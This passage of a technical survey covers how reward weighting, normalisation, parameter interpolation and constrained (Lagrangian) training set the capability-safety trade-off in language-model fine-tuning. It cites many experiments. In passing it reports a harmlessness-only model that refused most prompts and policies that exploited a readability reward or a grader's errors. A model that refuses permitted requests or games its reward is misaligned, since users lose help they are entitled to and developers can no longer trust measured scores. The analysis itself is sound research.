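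The difference in scale was only part of the problem. When the GRPO-trained Llama model translated into Chinese, 69% of its outputs were not in Chinese, because the readability measure rewarded text in other languages. After Ichihara and colleagues penalized outputs in the wrong language, the share fell to 1.2%, and the two methods had similar preference rates of 71.5% and 74%.

### What the weight means after normalisation

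When rewards are summed before normalisation, a reward with a small standard deviation has little influence, but the objective doesn't change. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) note in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that summing first keeps the raw weights, while normalising each reward first divides its weight by its standard deviation. With two objectives, separate normalisation multiplies the exchange rate w/(1 − w) by σ_s/σ_c, where σ_c and σ_s are the standard deviations of the two rewards. If σ_c is 0.1 and σ_s is 0.4, a nominal weight of 0.5 acts like a weight of 0.8. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also describes separate normalisation as implicit reward weighting.

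The effective weight can also drift during training. Suppose safety is scored 0 or 1 and the share of safe answers rises from 50% to 99%. The score's standard deviation across the whole batch falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so normalising over the batch multiplies the weight on safety by five. Normalising within small groups avoids most of this drift for 0-or-1 rewards, because the standard deviation in a group of four answers is 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four scores are equal.

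For rewards on a continuous scale, normalising within groups can set a different exchange rate between capability and safety on each prompt, so the result may not be Pareto optimal on average scores. Suppose one unit of capability counts as much as four units of safety on one prompt, but only one unit on another. If training has balanced the two objectives at these rates, giving up 0.01 of capability on the first prompt would raise safety there by about 0.04, and recovering 0.01 of capability on the second would lower safety there by about 0.01. If the prompts are equally common, average capability stays the same and average safety rises. The earlier proof that positive weights give a Pareto-optimal model doesn't apply, because it requires the same weights on every prompt.

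Summing the rewards first keeps the same exchange rate on every prompt, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel the weight. Suppose only capability varies among the answers to a maths problem. The weighted deviation from the mean is w·(c − c̄), where c̄ is the group's average, and the standard deviation of the sum is w·σ_c, so w cancels and the advantage is (c − c̄)/σ_c. On a harmful prompt where only safety varies, 1 − w cancels in the same way. If every training prompt tests only one of the two objectives, GRPO gives the same updates at every weight strictly between 0 and 1, and the models in a sweep over those weights differ only by noise.

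### GDPO and an insensitive weight

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within the group, applies the weights, adds the results, and normalises the total over the whole batch. The last step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so the weights no longer cancel on prompts that test only one objective.

*GDPO* argues that GRPO discards information, because it gives two answers advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, adds that GRPO can't distinguish answers with equal weighted sums, while normalising each reward separately can. But a weighted sum is supposed to treat such answers as equally good, so this isn't a fault if the developer means the weights literally. One of the examples in *GDPO* also fails. If three answers each earn exactly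 one of two binary rewards, the normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights their sum is zero under GDPO as well.

On tool calling, where a model must request the right function in the right format, GDPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so GDPO also changed the effective weights. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this change and how much from a more informative advantage. *Two is better than one* (2026) attributes a similar difference in its experiment to the scale of the rewards, because the reward with higher variance dominates when the rewards are summed before normalization.

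Liu and colleagues also varied a reward weight directly while training a seven-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on a length reward, which the model earned by staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME benchmark by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

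Cancellation may explain part of this for GRPO, because the length weight has no effect on a problem where every sampled answer is wrong. But GDPO, which doesn't cancel the weight, was almost as insensitive to it. The length limit may have been so easy to meet that a wide range of weights selected nearly the same model, as happens at a corner of the front. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers under both methods.

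### Correlated rewards and the KL penalty

Normalisation also changes the strength of the KL penalty. GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation σ but doesn't divide the penalty, so a penalty of β acts like a penalty of β·σ on the unnormalised reward. Since σ depends on w, the effective penalty varies across a sweep even when β is fixed. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.8, σ is 1 at either end of the sweep and about 0.32 at w = 0.5. Models trained near w = 0.5 can therefore move much further from the reference model than models trained at the ends.

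*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single reward can dominate this divisor. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance of the sum. The method keeps the weighted sum unchanged and replaces the divisor with one based only on the correlations between rewards. Its average score on four coding benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's at all four model sizes. GDPO scored within 0.2 points of GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest, so its advantage over GRPO may depend on the task.

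Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the correlation between the rewards before applying the weights. For two rewards of equal variance with weights a > b > 0, this makes the smaller weight negative when the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). With weights of 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on safety, a correlation above about 0.47 would make training lower the safety reward. In their maths experiment, with weights of 1 and 0.3 on two nearly identical rewards, the reward with the smaller weight fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A negative weight also removes the guarantee that a maximiser is Pareto optimal.

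A simpler choice is to measure each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before the sweep, and use the same values in every run. The exchange rate then stays fixed, and the developer can calculate it. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation task, fixed scaling prevented exploitation of the readability reward almost as well as normalising within groups did. However, the measured values may not suit new data. Ichihara and colleagues measured theirs on translation data from 2021 and warn that other translation data have different statistics across domains, which makes learning unstable.

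## Trade-off curves measured on language models

### Tool-using agents

An agent can do harm through its tools even when the request is legitimate. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied this on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. One task is to raise a patient's dose of metformin, with no new dose specified. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg and updated the record, which scored 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

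Plaut trained four open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization. The training data were pairs of recorded agent runs in which one run scored higher on safety, on helpfulness, or on the plain average of the two. Each model went through five training plans, at two strengths of the KL penalty and with three random splits of the tasks. Two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, did the grading. Agents trained on one grader's scores received their final scores from the other, on 72 tasks outside their training data. Averaging the published scores over agents and graders gives these results for the weaker penalty:

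| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Average of both | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Across all models, plans and penalties, changes in safety and helpfulness from the original model were negatively correlated (R² = 0.77). Runs with more trainable parameters gave an R² of 0.75. Training on the average of both scores produced another point near the same line, not a clear Pareto improvement. The only weighted sum among the five plans used equal weights, so the experiment did not sweep the weights.

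The line may mostly reflect how much safety training took effect. Helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness unchanged, so most of the changes in the table come from safety training. Plaut reports that 84% of the safety gain remained after later helpfulness training, but acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective.

Joint training also fell short of the best average of the two scores, reaching 1.90 while safety training alone reached 1.94. The difference is small, but joint training was meant to raise this average and should have done better. It had far less data, with 2,093 pairs from one grader and 3,580 from the other, compared with more than 10,000 for each single objective. Plaut compensated by making three passes through the data instead of one, but notes that this is no substitute for more examples.

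The observed trade-off isn't inherent in the tasks. An agent that uses its tools to find the missing information before acting typically scores 3 on both objectives, and GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the recorded runs, averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety. However, these scores don't show that the four smaller models could avoid the trade-off with this kind of training.

A measured safety tax also compares only two models, so it gives an average exchange rate between them rather than a curve. The STAR-1 training described earlier raised a reasoning model's safety by 38.7 points and lowered its capability by 4.0. The versions before and after training have equal weighted sums when the weight on capability is w = 38.7/(38.7 + 4.0), or about 0.91, and the original scores higher only above that weight. The same calculation for safety-only training of the agents in the table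 gives about 0.6. The two weights aren't comparable because the benchmarks use different units.

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences in 2022, the model's scores on several public language benchmarks fell. OpenAI reduced these drops by adding the pretraining loss, with a fixed weight, to the alignment objective.

### Sweeps with one run per weight

The distance from the reference model varies along a sweep at fixed β. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) instead aimed for a KL divergence of 0.1 in every run, using a controller that adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near that target. It trained Alpaca 7B on hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and varied the weight on helpfulness.

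Fixing the KL divergence guarantees, as fixing β does not, that every Pareto-optimal policy within the limit maximises the weighted sum for some weight, and that raising w can't lower expected capability. Policies with a divergence of at most 0.1 form a convex set, because the divergence is a convex function of the answer probabilities. Expected rewards are linear in those probabilities, so the set of attainable expected rewards is convex too.

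In the earlier example with two answers, scoring (0.5, 1) and (0.4, 0), expected capability fell from 0.499 to 0.462 as w went from 0 to 1 at fixed β. If the divergence is fixed at 0.1 instead, the best policy picks the better answer 72% of the time at every weight, so its expected scores stay at (0.472, 0.72). A real run only approximates this, since neither the controller nor the optimiser is exact.

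Takakura and colleagues also studied how to train a model for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a reward model chooses one. They trained some models on the usual weighted sum of expected rewards and others on the rewards expected after choosing the best of four answers. The models trained for selection produced a better trade-off curve with best-of-four sampling, but did not outperform the others when each model gave only one answer.

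A toy problem from the same paper illustrates the change. An answer is a number y between 0 and 1, with two rewards, 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². With equal weights and one answer, the best policy is to always choose y = 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both rewards. With best-of-two sampling, the best policy is to choose y uniformly at random. A single random answer averages 0.667 on each reward, but the better of two averages 0.833 on the reward used to choose it.

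However, the pair (0.833, 0.833) combines scores from answers given to two different users. One user gets the answer with the higher first reward, and the other gets the answer with the higher second reward. If a developer needs each answer to be both helpful and harmless, both scores on the plot must come from the same answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, compared a weighted sum with other methods on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They also trained a model on each reward alone. Their method, GAPO, rescales the gradients of the two objectives and searches for steps that improve both. The table gives average rewards on about 8,200 test prompts. For GAPO, it shows the better-scoring of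 the method's two versions.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. Choosing between the two single-objective models with equal probability would give expected scores of about (1.2, 0.6), which are worse than the starting model's on both objectives. GAPO's result lies far above the line segment between the two models' scores, so the front bulges outward overall, although it could have smaller inward bends.

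Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, ran a larger set of sweeps on the same dataset. They trained separate models at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, starting from an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters and three Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion. They did this once with GRPO and once with GDPO, for 40 models in total, and scored one answer from each model to each of 1,354 test prompts.

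A reversal occurs when an objective's average score falls as its weight rises to the next setting. Five weights allow eight reversals per sweep, or 32 across the four base models. GRPO had four reversals and GDPO had five. Scores unrelated to the weight would produce about 16, so the weight controlled the balance, though not perfectly. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, where a program can check both objectives, each method had only two reversals.

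### Interpolating trained parameters

Rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers all weights with two training runs. One run trains parameters θ_c for capability alone, and the other trains θ_s for safety alone, usually from the same starting model. For a weight w, the developer then uses

w·θ_c + (1 − w)·θ_s.

As with any blend of parameters, the resulting scores may be higher or lower than the weighted average of the original scores.

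Interpolation reproduces an exact weight sweep in the simple case where each score is the negative squared distance from its own best parameters, so that c = −‖θ − θ_c‖² and s = −‖θ − θ_s‖². Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives θ = w·θ_c + (1 − w)·θ_s, which is the rewarded soup for that weight.

The match can fail when the two scores depend on different parameters to different degrees. Take two parameters x and y, with

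c = −4(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and s = −x² − 4y².

The best settings are (1, 1) for capability and (0, 0) for safety, so the soup at w = 0.5 is (0.5, 0.5), which scores −1.25 on both objectives. Optimizing the weighted sum instead gives x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, which scores −0.8 on both. It scores higher because x can be close to its best value for capability while y is close to its best value for safety, whereas x and y are always equal in the soup.

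Experiments with language models disagree about how much this costs. In the Mistral experiment, Li and colleagues found that the curve from the weighted sum completely dominated the one from rewarded soups. But when Karouzos and Aletras interpolated between their GDPO models at w = 0 and w = 1, the results on the Qwen models were about as good as five separate runs:

| Base model | Hypervolume, interpolation | Hypervolume, five GDPO runs |
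|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.737 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.748 | 0.752 |

The distance between the two trained models may explain the disagreement. Over a short distance, a smooth score is close to linear or quadratic, which makes interpolation more reliable. In the Mistral experiment, the two models' scores differed by 16.7 on helpfulness and 24.8 on harmlessness. On the Qwen models, neither score varied by more than 0.64 across all five GDPO runs. The reward models aren't identical, but the difference in spread is large.

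The corresponding Olmo results are hard to interpret. Interpolation gave a much higher hypervolume than five runs, 0.624 against 0.463. Helpfulness rose at every step of the interpolation, by 2.95 in total, but the GDPO runs that supposedly supplied its two ends differ in helpfulness by at most 0.53, so the two sets of scores can't come from the same models under the same evaluation.

### Models that take the weight as an input

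A developer can also train one model to respond to the weight. The simplest way is prompt conditioning, which writes the weights into the prompt and rewards each answer according to them. LambdaMix, the method that Karouzos and Aletras propose, changes the network's parameters instead. It adds two low-rank adapters to a frozen model. An adapter is a product of two thin matrices, B and A, which has far fewer trainable numbers than the layer it modifies. For weight w, the layer becomes

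W₀ + k·[w·B_cA_c + (1 − w)·B_sA_s],

where W₀ is the frozen layer and k is a constant. Unlike in rewarded soups, the two adapters learn together. For each training update, the method chooses a weight, generates answers with the corresponding mixture, and uses the same weight to combine the normalised rewards. Both adapters receive feedback on both objectives whenever neither weight is zero.

Training doesn't use all weights equally. It starts at w = 0.5 and cycles through four settings, two of which move towards the ends and are within 0.01 of w = 0 and w = 1 after about 50 of the 500 updates. The third setting is equal weights (w = 0.5), and the fourth is drawn at random and moves towards an end. Results at most of the eleven test weights, which run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, therefore depend on how well the adapters work at mixtures that later training did not use.

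The table compares how LambdaMix and prompt conditioning perform on helpfulness and harmlessness. A setting is non-dominated if no other tested setting of the same method is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The eleven weights form ten adjacent pairs, so each objective can have at most ten reversals.

| Base model | LambdaMix: non-dominated | LambdaMix: reversals, helpfulness / harmlessness | Prompt: non-dominated | Prompt: reversals, helpfulness / harmlessness |
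|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 11 | 0 / 0 | 1 | 5 / 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 0 / 3 | 4 | 6 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 1 / 0 | 5 | 3 / 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10 | 1 / 0 | 4 | 5 / 1 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weight varied LambdaMix's average helpfulness over a range of 1.93 and its harmlessness over a range of 1.98, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for prompt conditioning. Each method used 32,000 generated answers in training, compared with 160,000 for five separate runs.

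The trade-off in these averages doesn't hold on every prompt. On a prompt about manipulation techniques in marketing, the Qwen3.5-9B model scored (4.7, 10.6) at w = 0, (5.7, 5.8) at w = 0.5 and (8.0, 7.8) at w = 1. The model trained for helpfulness alone therefore scored higher on both objectives than the one trained with equal weights.

LambdaMix also had a higher hypervolume than prompt conditioning on Qwen3.5-9B (0.874 against 0.776), but this is poor evidence of better control because most of LambdaMix's hypervolume comes from one setting. The calculation rescales both scores so that −9 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1. LambdaMix's balanced setting, which scores (5.586, 8.487), dominates an area of 0.787 by itself, and the other ten settings add only 0.086.

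An ablation, which removes parts of a method to measure their effect, separates control from overall quality more clearly. Karouzos and Aletras trained the same two-adapter network with the mixture and the reward weights both fixed at one half, then tested it at all eleven mixtures. Neither score varied by more than 0.17, yet the hypervolume was 0.820, compared with 0.741 for the five GDPO models. More than half of LambdaMix's advantage over those models therefore appeared without varying the weight during training, perhaps because the two-adapter network learns faster. The wide range of balances appeared only when the mixture and the reward weights varied together during training.

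### Weights that change during training

Some methods set the weights during training. One version of Dynamic Reward Weighting (Lu et al., 2025) computes them from the gradients of the objectives. Such a method doesn't maximise one fixed weighted sum. If the weights settle, an ordinary run with the final weights fixed throughout might also have produced the final model. If they keep changing, the final model may not suit any of the weights used during training.

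Karouzos and Aletras trained a single Qwen3.5-9B model with Dynamic Reward Weighting, and it dominated an area of 0.732. The GDPO model trained at equal weights dominated 0.726. All five GDPO models together dominated 0.741, but comparing this with 0.732 would be unfair because a set of models can cover more area than one model.

Weights can also change indirectly. P-GAPO, a version of GAPO that accepts user-chosen weights, divides each objective's gradient by its length before adding them. The exchange rate between capability and safety then becomes

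[w/(1 − w)]·‖∇s‖/‖∇c‖,

which changes whenever the gradient lengths do. The chosen w therefore doesn't fix the final balance. In the middle of a smooth front, the two gradients point in opposite directions, and scaling both to length 1 leaves a combined step of length |2w − 1| towards the favoured objective. With exact gradients, the step vanishes only at w = 0.5. At w = 0.6 and w = 0.8, training would keep moving towards the capability end of the front, only at different speeds, so the final balance would depend on when training stops.

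Noise in the gradients weakens this effect, and Li and colleagues did obtain a range of balances. P-GAPO generally outperformed the weighted sum at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. But the same weight gives a different trade-off in each method, so comparing whole curves is fairer than comparing weight by weight.

### Errors in reading an empirical front

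Noise alone can produce something that looks like a front. Suppose eleven settings have identical true scores, and independent measurement errors affect both objectives. Sort the settings from highest to lowest measured capability. A setting is non-dominated only if its safety score is higher than all those before it. The chance of this is 1 for the first setting, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The expected number of non-dominated settings is therefore

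1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 ≈ 3.0.

The standard deviation is about 1.2, so prompt conditioning's five and four non-dominated settings on the larger Qwen models aren't far from what noise could produce, while LambdaMix's ten are well outside that range. Under the same assumptions, each objective would have five reversals on average, with a standard deviation of one. LambdaMix had at most one reversal per objective on these models, while prompt conditioning had five for helpfulness on Qwen3.6-27B.

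Counting non-dominated points can also understate a method's success. If neighbouring settings have slightly different true scores, a small measurement error can make one appear to dominate the other. Scoring all settings on the same prompts helps, because every setting is then tested on the same difficult prompts. Developers can estimate the remaining noise from how much the difference between two settings' scores varies across prompts.

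Small test sets make fine comparisons unreliable. Karouzos and Aletras also trained models to rewrite online comments to reveal less about the writer, and tested them on 111 comments. A different result on one comment changes the privacy score by 0.009, which is the entire range that prompt conditioning covered on Qwen3.5-9B. LambdaMix's range of 0.072 corresponds to eight comments.

Larger test sets don't remove variation between training runs. LambdaMix's eleven settings all come from one run, so a smooth curve through them doesn't show that another run would give the same curve. Karouzos and Aletras report no repeated runs, and SURF's summarisation test had the same limitation. Plaut's three task splits each involved new training, so they capture some of the variation between runs.

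Choosing the points with the best measured scores also overstates their quality. If eleven settings are equally good and their measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score exceeds the true value by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. A developer can correct for this by choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on another.

The choice of grader is another source of bias. Li and colleagues used the same two reward models to train and grade the policies in their sweep, so a policy that exploited an error in those models would move the plotted curve outward. Their comparison of GAPO's two versions shows how much the grader can matter. On the hh-rlhf test prompts, the reward models gave the versions nearly equal averages of 11.19 and 11.23, but GPT-4o, grading answers to other prompts, clearly preferred the version with the lower average.

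Takakura and colleagues graded responses with larger reward models than they used for training, and Plaut swapped graders between training and testing. Both precautions reduce the incentive to exploit one particular model, but different graders may still share errors. Their scores can also differ in overall level. Before training, Plaut's four agents averaged 1.57 for safety when graded by Qwen and 1.13 when graded by GPT-5 mini, so points from different graders don't belong on the same curve.

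Even without noise or grading errors, the best points found may lie well below the true front. LambdaMix's balanced setting scored higher on both objectives than all five GRPO models trained from Qwen3.5-9B, although the GRPO sweep had looked successful, with four non-dominated models and only one reversal out of a possible eight. The sweep had measured the trade-off only among the models that its training produced, and a different training method moved the whole curve.

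## Other ways to combine the two objectives

In the changed three-model example, with scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9), no weight selects model 2 because it lies below the line segment between the other two. Several other rules do select it. The last column shows an even mix of models 1 and 3, which is an option if the developer may choose between them at random.

| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Even mix |
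|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighted sum (highest wins) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Capability, if safety is at least 0.5 (highest wins) | excluded | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Larger shortfall from (0.9, 0.9) (lowest wins) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls from (1, 1) (lowest wins) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Capability times safety (highest wins) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

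Every rule except the weighted sum selects model 2 from the three models. But an even mix of models 1 and 3 scores (0.55, 0.55), which beats model 2 under all five rules. Under the limit, the developer can do better by using model 1 four times out of seven and model 3 otherwise, which gives (0.6, 0.5). Reaching model 2 is therefore an advantage only when the developer can't randomise, or when a mixture's average scores are acceptable but some of its individual answers are not.

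### Which points each rule can reach

Maximising capability subject to a lower limit on safety can reach every point of the front, whatever its shape. To get a Pareto-optimal pair (c\*, s\*), the developer requires s ≥ s\*. No model can meet this limit with more capability, because it would dominate the pair. When models tie on capability, however, this method may return one that is not Pareto-optimal. For example, a fourth model that scored (0.5, 0.6) would dominate model 2, but both would have the highest capability available at s ≥ 0.5, so training could return either.

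Tchebycheff scalarization (also spelled Chebyshev), the third rule in the table, minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. It can also reach the whole front. If a Pareto-optimal pair has positive shortfalls a and b, weights of 1/a and 1/b make both weighted shortfalls equal to 1. A model whose larger weighted shortfall was below 1 would be closer to the ideal on both objectives and so would dominate the pair, which is impossible because the pair is Pareto optimal. When models tie, the rule can again return one that is only weakly Pareto optimal. Adding a small multiple of the total shortfall breaks these ties. *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) reports that this augmented version reaches exactly the properly efficient points.

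A Tchebycheff weight sets the ratio of the capability and safety shortfalls, not an exchange rate between the two objectives. With weight w on the capability shortfall and 1 − w on the safety shortfall, the solution on a continuous front normally satisfies w·(0.9 − c) = (1 − w)·(0.9 − s). In the three-model list, model 2 is the best choice for every w between about 0.36 and 0.64.

The sum of squared shortfalls is the p = 2 case of the power sum w·aᵖ + (1 − w)·bᵖ. At p = 1 this is equivalent to the weighted sum, and as p grows, the larger shortfall makes up more of the total. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) treats the weighted sum and Tchebycheff scalarization as the p = 1 and p = ∞ members of one family. With shortfalls measured from (1, 1), model 2 has the lowest power sum at equal weights once p exceeds about 1.35. At lower p,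 it does not have the lowest sum at any weights.

For a finite list, some p is large enough to reach every Pareto-optimal model. Neussel and Stein point out in their earlier paper that calculating a sufficient p can take as many operations as comparing all the models directly. On a continuous front, even a very large p can fail at an inward corner. Their later paper gives an example in which two straight pieces meet at such a corner. For any finite p, the curves of equal value are smooth, so a curve through the corner has only one slope there and must cross the front on at least one side. A Tchebycheff curve has a right-angled corner, which fits into the corner of the front without crossing it.

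A power sum can still come close. Scale the shortfalls to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the target is properly efficient with a trade-off limit M of at least 1. Give its shortfalls a and b weights of 1/aᵖ and 1/bᵖ, so that its power sum is 2. Any model that differs from the target by ε or more on some objective has a shortfall at least ε/M larger than the target's, either because it is that much worse or because it had to pay for a gain. Since a and b are at most 1, that term alone is at least (1 + ε/M)ᵖ. It exceeds 2 when

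p > log 2 / log(1 + ε/M),

so the minimiser then lies within ε of the target on both objectives. For ε = 0.1, this requires p of about 14 when M is 2 and about 70 when M is 10. A shortfall of 0.5 raised to the power 70 is about 10⁻²¹, which is why Neussel and Stein reformulate the sum for stable computation.

Gradient training has a different difficulty with Tchebycheff scalarization, because the gradient jumps whenever the other shortfall becomes the larger one. A smooth version replaces the maximum of weighted shortfalls A and B with

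μ·log(exp(A/μ) + exp(B/μ)),

which exceeds the maximum by at most μ·log 2. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, used smooth Tchebycheff scalarization to train policies on resource-allocation problems, some of which have fronts that bend inward. But being able to select a point doesn't mean that training will find it, as the Deep Sea Treasure experiment showed for the ordinary version.

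### Training under a limit

Most constrained training turns the constraint back into a weighted sum. To maximise capability c subject to safety s ≥ b, the developer trains on the Lagrangian c + λ·(s − b), raising λ while s is below b and lowering it, but never below zero, while s is above b. For any given λ, this is equivalent to a weighted sum with weight w = 1/(1 + λ) on capability.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this to language models. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, using a moving average of the cost. It splits the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. If s is the negative of cost, the language model therefore trains on

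w·c + (1 − w)·s − (β/2)·KL.

Safe RLHF changes the balance between the objectives during training but keeps the strength of the KL penalty fixed. *BeaverTails* (2023) used this method on Alpaca-7B and reported that a cost model gave lower costs to the trained model's answers on red-team prompts, which are written to provoke harmful output.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also process images, gives the multiplier's update as

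ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·J,

where J is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit and α is a step size. The multiplier stays positive, but the factor λ on the right makes a small multiplier slow to recover. At λ = 0.01, a violation moves ln λ only a hundredth as far as it would at λ = 1.

Adjusting λ doesn't recover the trade-offs that the weighted sum misses. With the limit s ≥ 0.5, the three models have Lagrangian values of 0.9 − 0.3λ, 0.5 and 0.2 + 0.4λ. Model 1 is best when λ is below 1, and model 3 is best when it is above 1. At λ = 1 both score 0.6, so model 2 is never best. Training keeps switching between models 1 and 3, much as the policy did in the monitoring problem. The average over the run approaches the best mixture, (0.6, 0.5), but the final model either violates the safety limit or is much less capable than model 2.

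Unlike a weighted sum, a penalty that applies only below the safety limit gives no credit for safety above it. If the developer subtracts 2 units of capability per unit of missing safety, model 1 scores 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, model 2 scores 0.5 and model 3 scores 0.2. Any penalty rate above 4/3 selects model 2. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted multiplier.

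*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates another reason multiplier training can cycle, using a problem in which one variable maximises x·y and the other minimises it. Each simultaneous gradient step of size α multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the pair spirals outward to about 145 times its starting distance in 1,000 steps. The average over steps may still converge, but developers deploy the model from the last step. The example has no KL penalty, which can damp the cycle, so it doesn't show that language-model training will diverge.

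The optimistic method predicts the next values of the policy and the multiplier, then uses these predictions to correct the actual update. The last policy provably converges to the optimum if training can set every answer's probability exactly. For a neural network, the proof guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation error and on the policies that the network can't represent.

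With a KL penalty and unrestricted policies, the developer can search for the multiplier directly, because each λ has one best policy, whose expected safety can't fall as λ rises. In the three-answer example with β = 0.2 and the weight on capability kept at 1, expected safety is 0.48 at λ = 1 and 0.89 at λ = 1.5. The λ that meets a safety limit of 0.7 exactly is therefore between 1 and 1.5, and repeatedly halving that interval gives λ ≈ 1.21.

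Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this search without retraining the language model. They sample answers to a small set of calibration prompts, reweight them to estimate the average cost at each λ, and choose λ by binary search. The finished system then uses best-of-N sampling, scoring each answer by its reward minus λ times its cost. They report that this performed nearly as well as methods that fine-tune the model. However, always choosing the top answer differs from sampling from the policy used in the search, so the average cost may not exactly equal the limit. The chosen λ can also become wrong if users send different kinds of prompts.

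Another 2025 method avoids training separate reward and cost models. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, have one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harm, but none for the combination r − λ·cost. They first train a policy π_r on the helpfulness comparisons alone. For two answers to the same prompt, the formula for the best KL-regularised policy then gives

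difference in cost = (β/λ)·difference in log(π_r/π),

where π is the policy that trades off both objectives. The reference policy cancels. They can therefore train π on the harm comparisons, lowering the probability of the more harmful answer relative to π_r. This takes two trained models instead of three. They report results comparable to P-SACPO, an earlier two-model method without a theoretical guarantee.

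### What a limit asks the developer to know

A weight sets how much capability makes up for a given loss of safety, but lets the level of safety vary. Suppose a cautious model scores 0.6 on both capability and safety, while a bolder one scores 0.8 on capability and 0.3 on safety. At equal weights, the cautious model wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If better data raises the bolder model's capability to 0.95, its weighted sum becomes 0.625 and the choice switches to it, halving safety. With a limit that requires safety of at least 0.5, the cautious model remains the choice.

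But the same limit rules out a model at (0.95, 0.49) in favor of one at (0.3, 0.5), a choice few developers would want. The multiplier λ can help developers spot such cases because it measures how quickly the best attainable value of c − β·KL falls as the limit tightens. Chittepu and colleagues call the multiplier a "shadow price for harmfulness". At λ = 1.21, raising the required safety by 0.01 lowers that value by about 0.012. A very large multiplier means that a slightly looser limit would allow much more capability. If no policy meets the limit, λ grows without bound.

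To set a weight, a developer must know how much one objective is worth in units of the other, which is hard when both scores come from reward models. A limit on harm avoids that comparison, but it requires harm scores with a meaningful zero point, and preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every harm score would change neither the reward model's training loss nor the choice under a weighted sum, but it could put every answer over a limit of zero. The developer therefore also needs labels that mark individual answers as safe or unsafe. A limit on the share of unsafe answers is easier to interpret if the grader is reliable.

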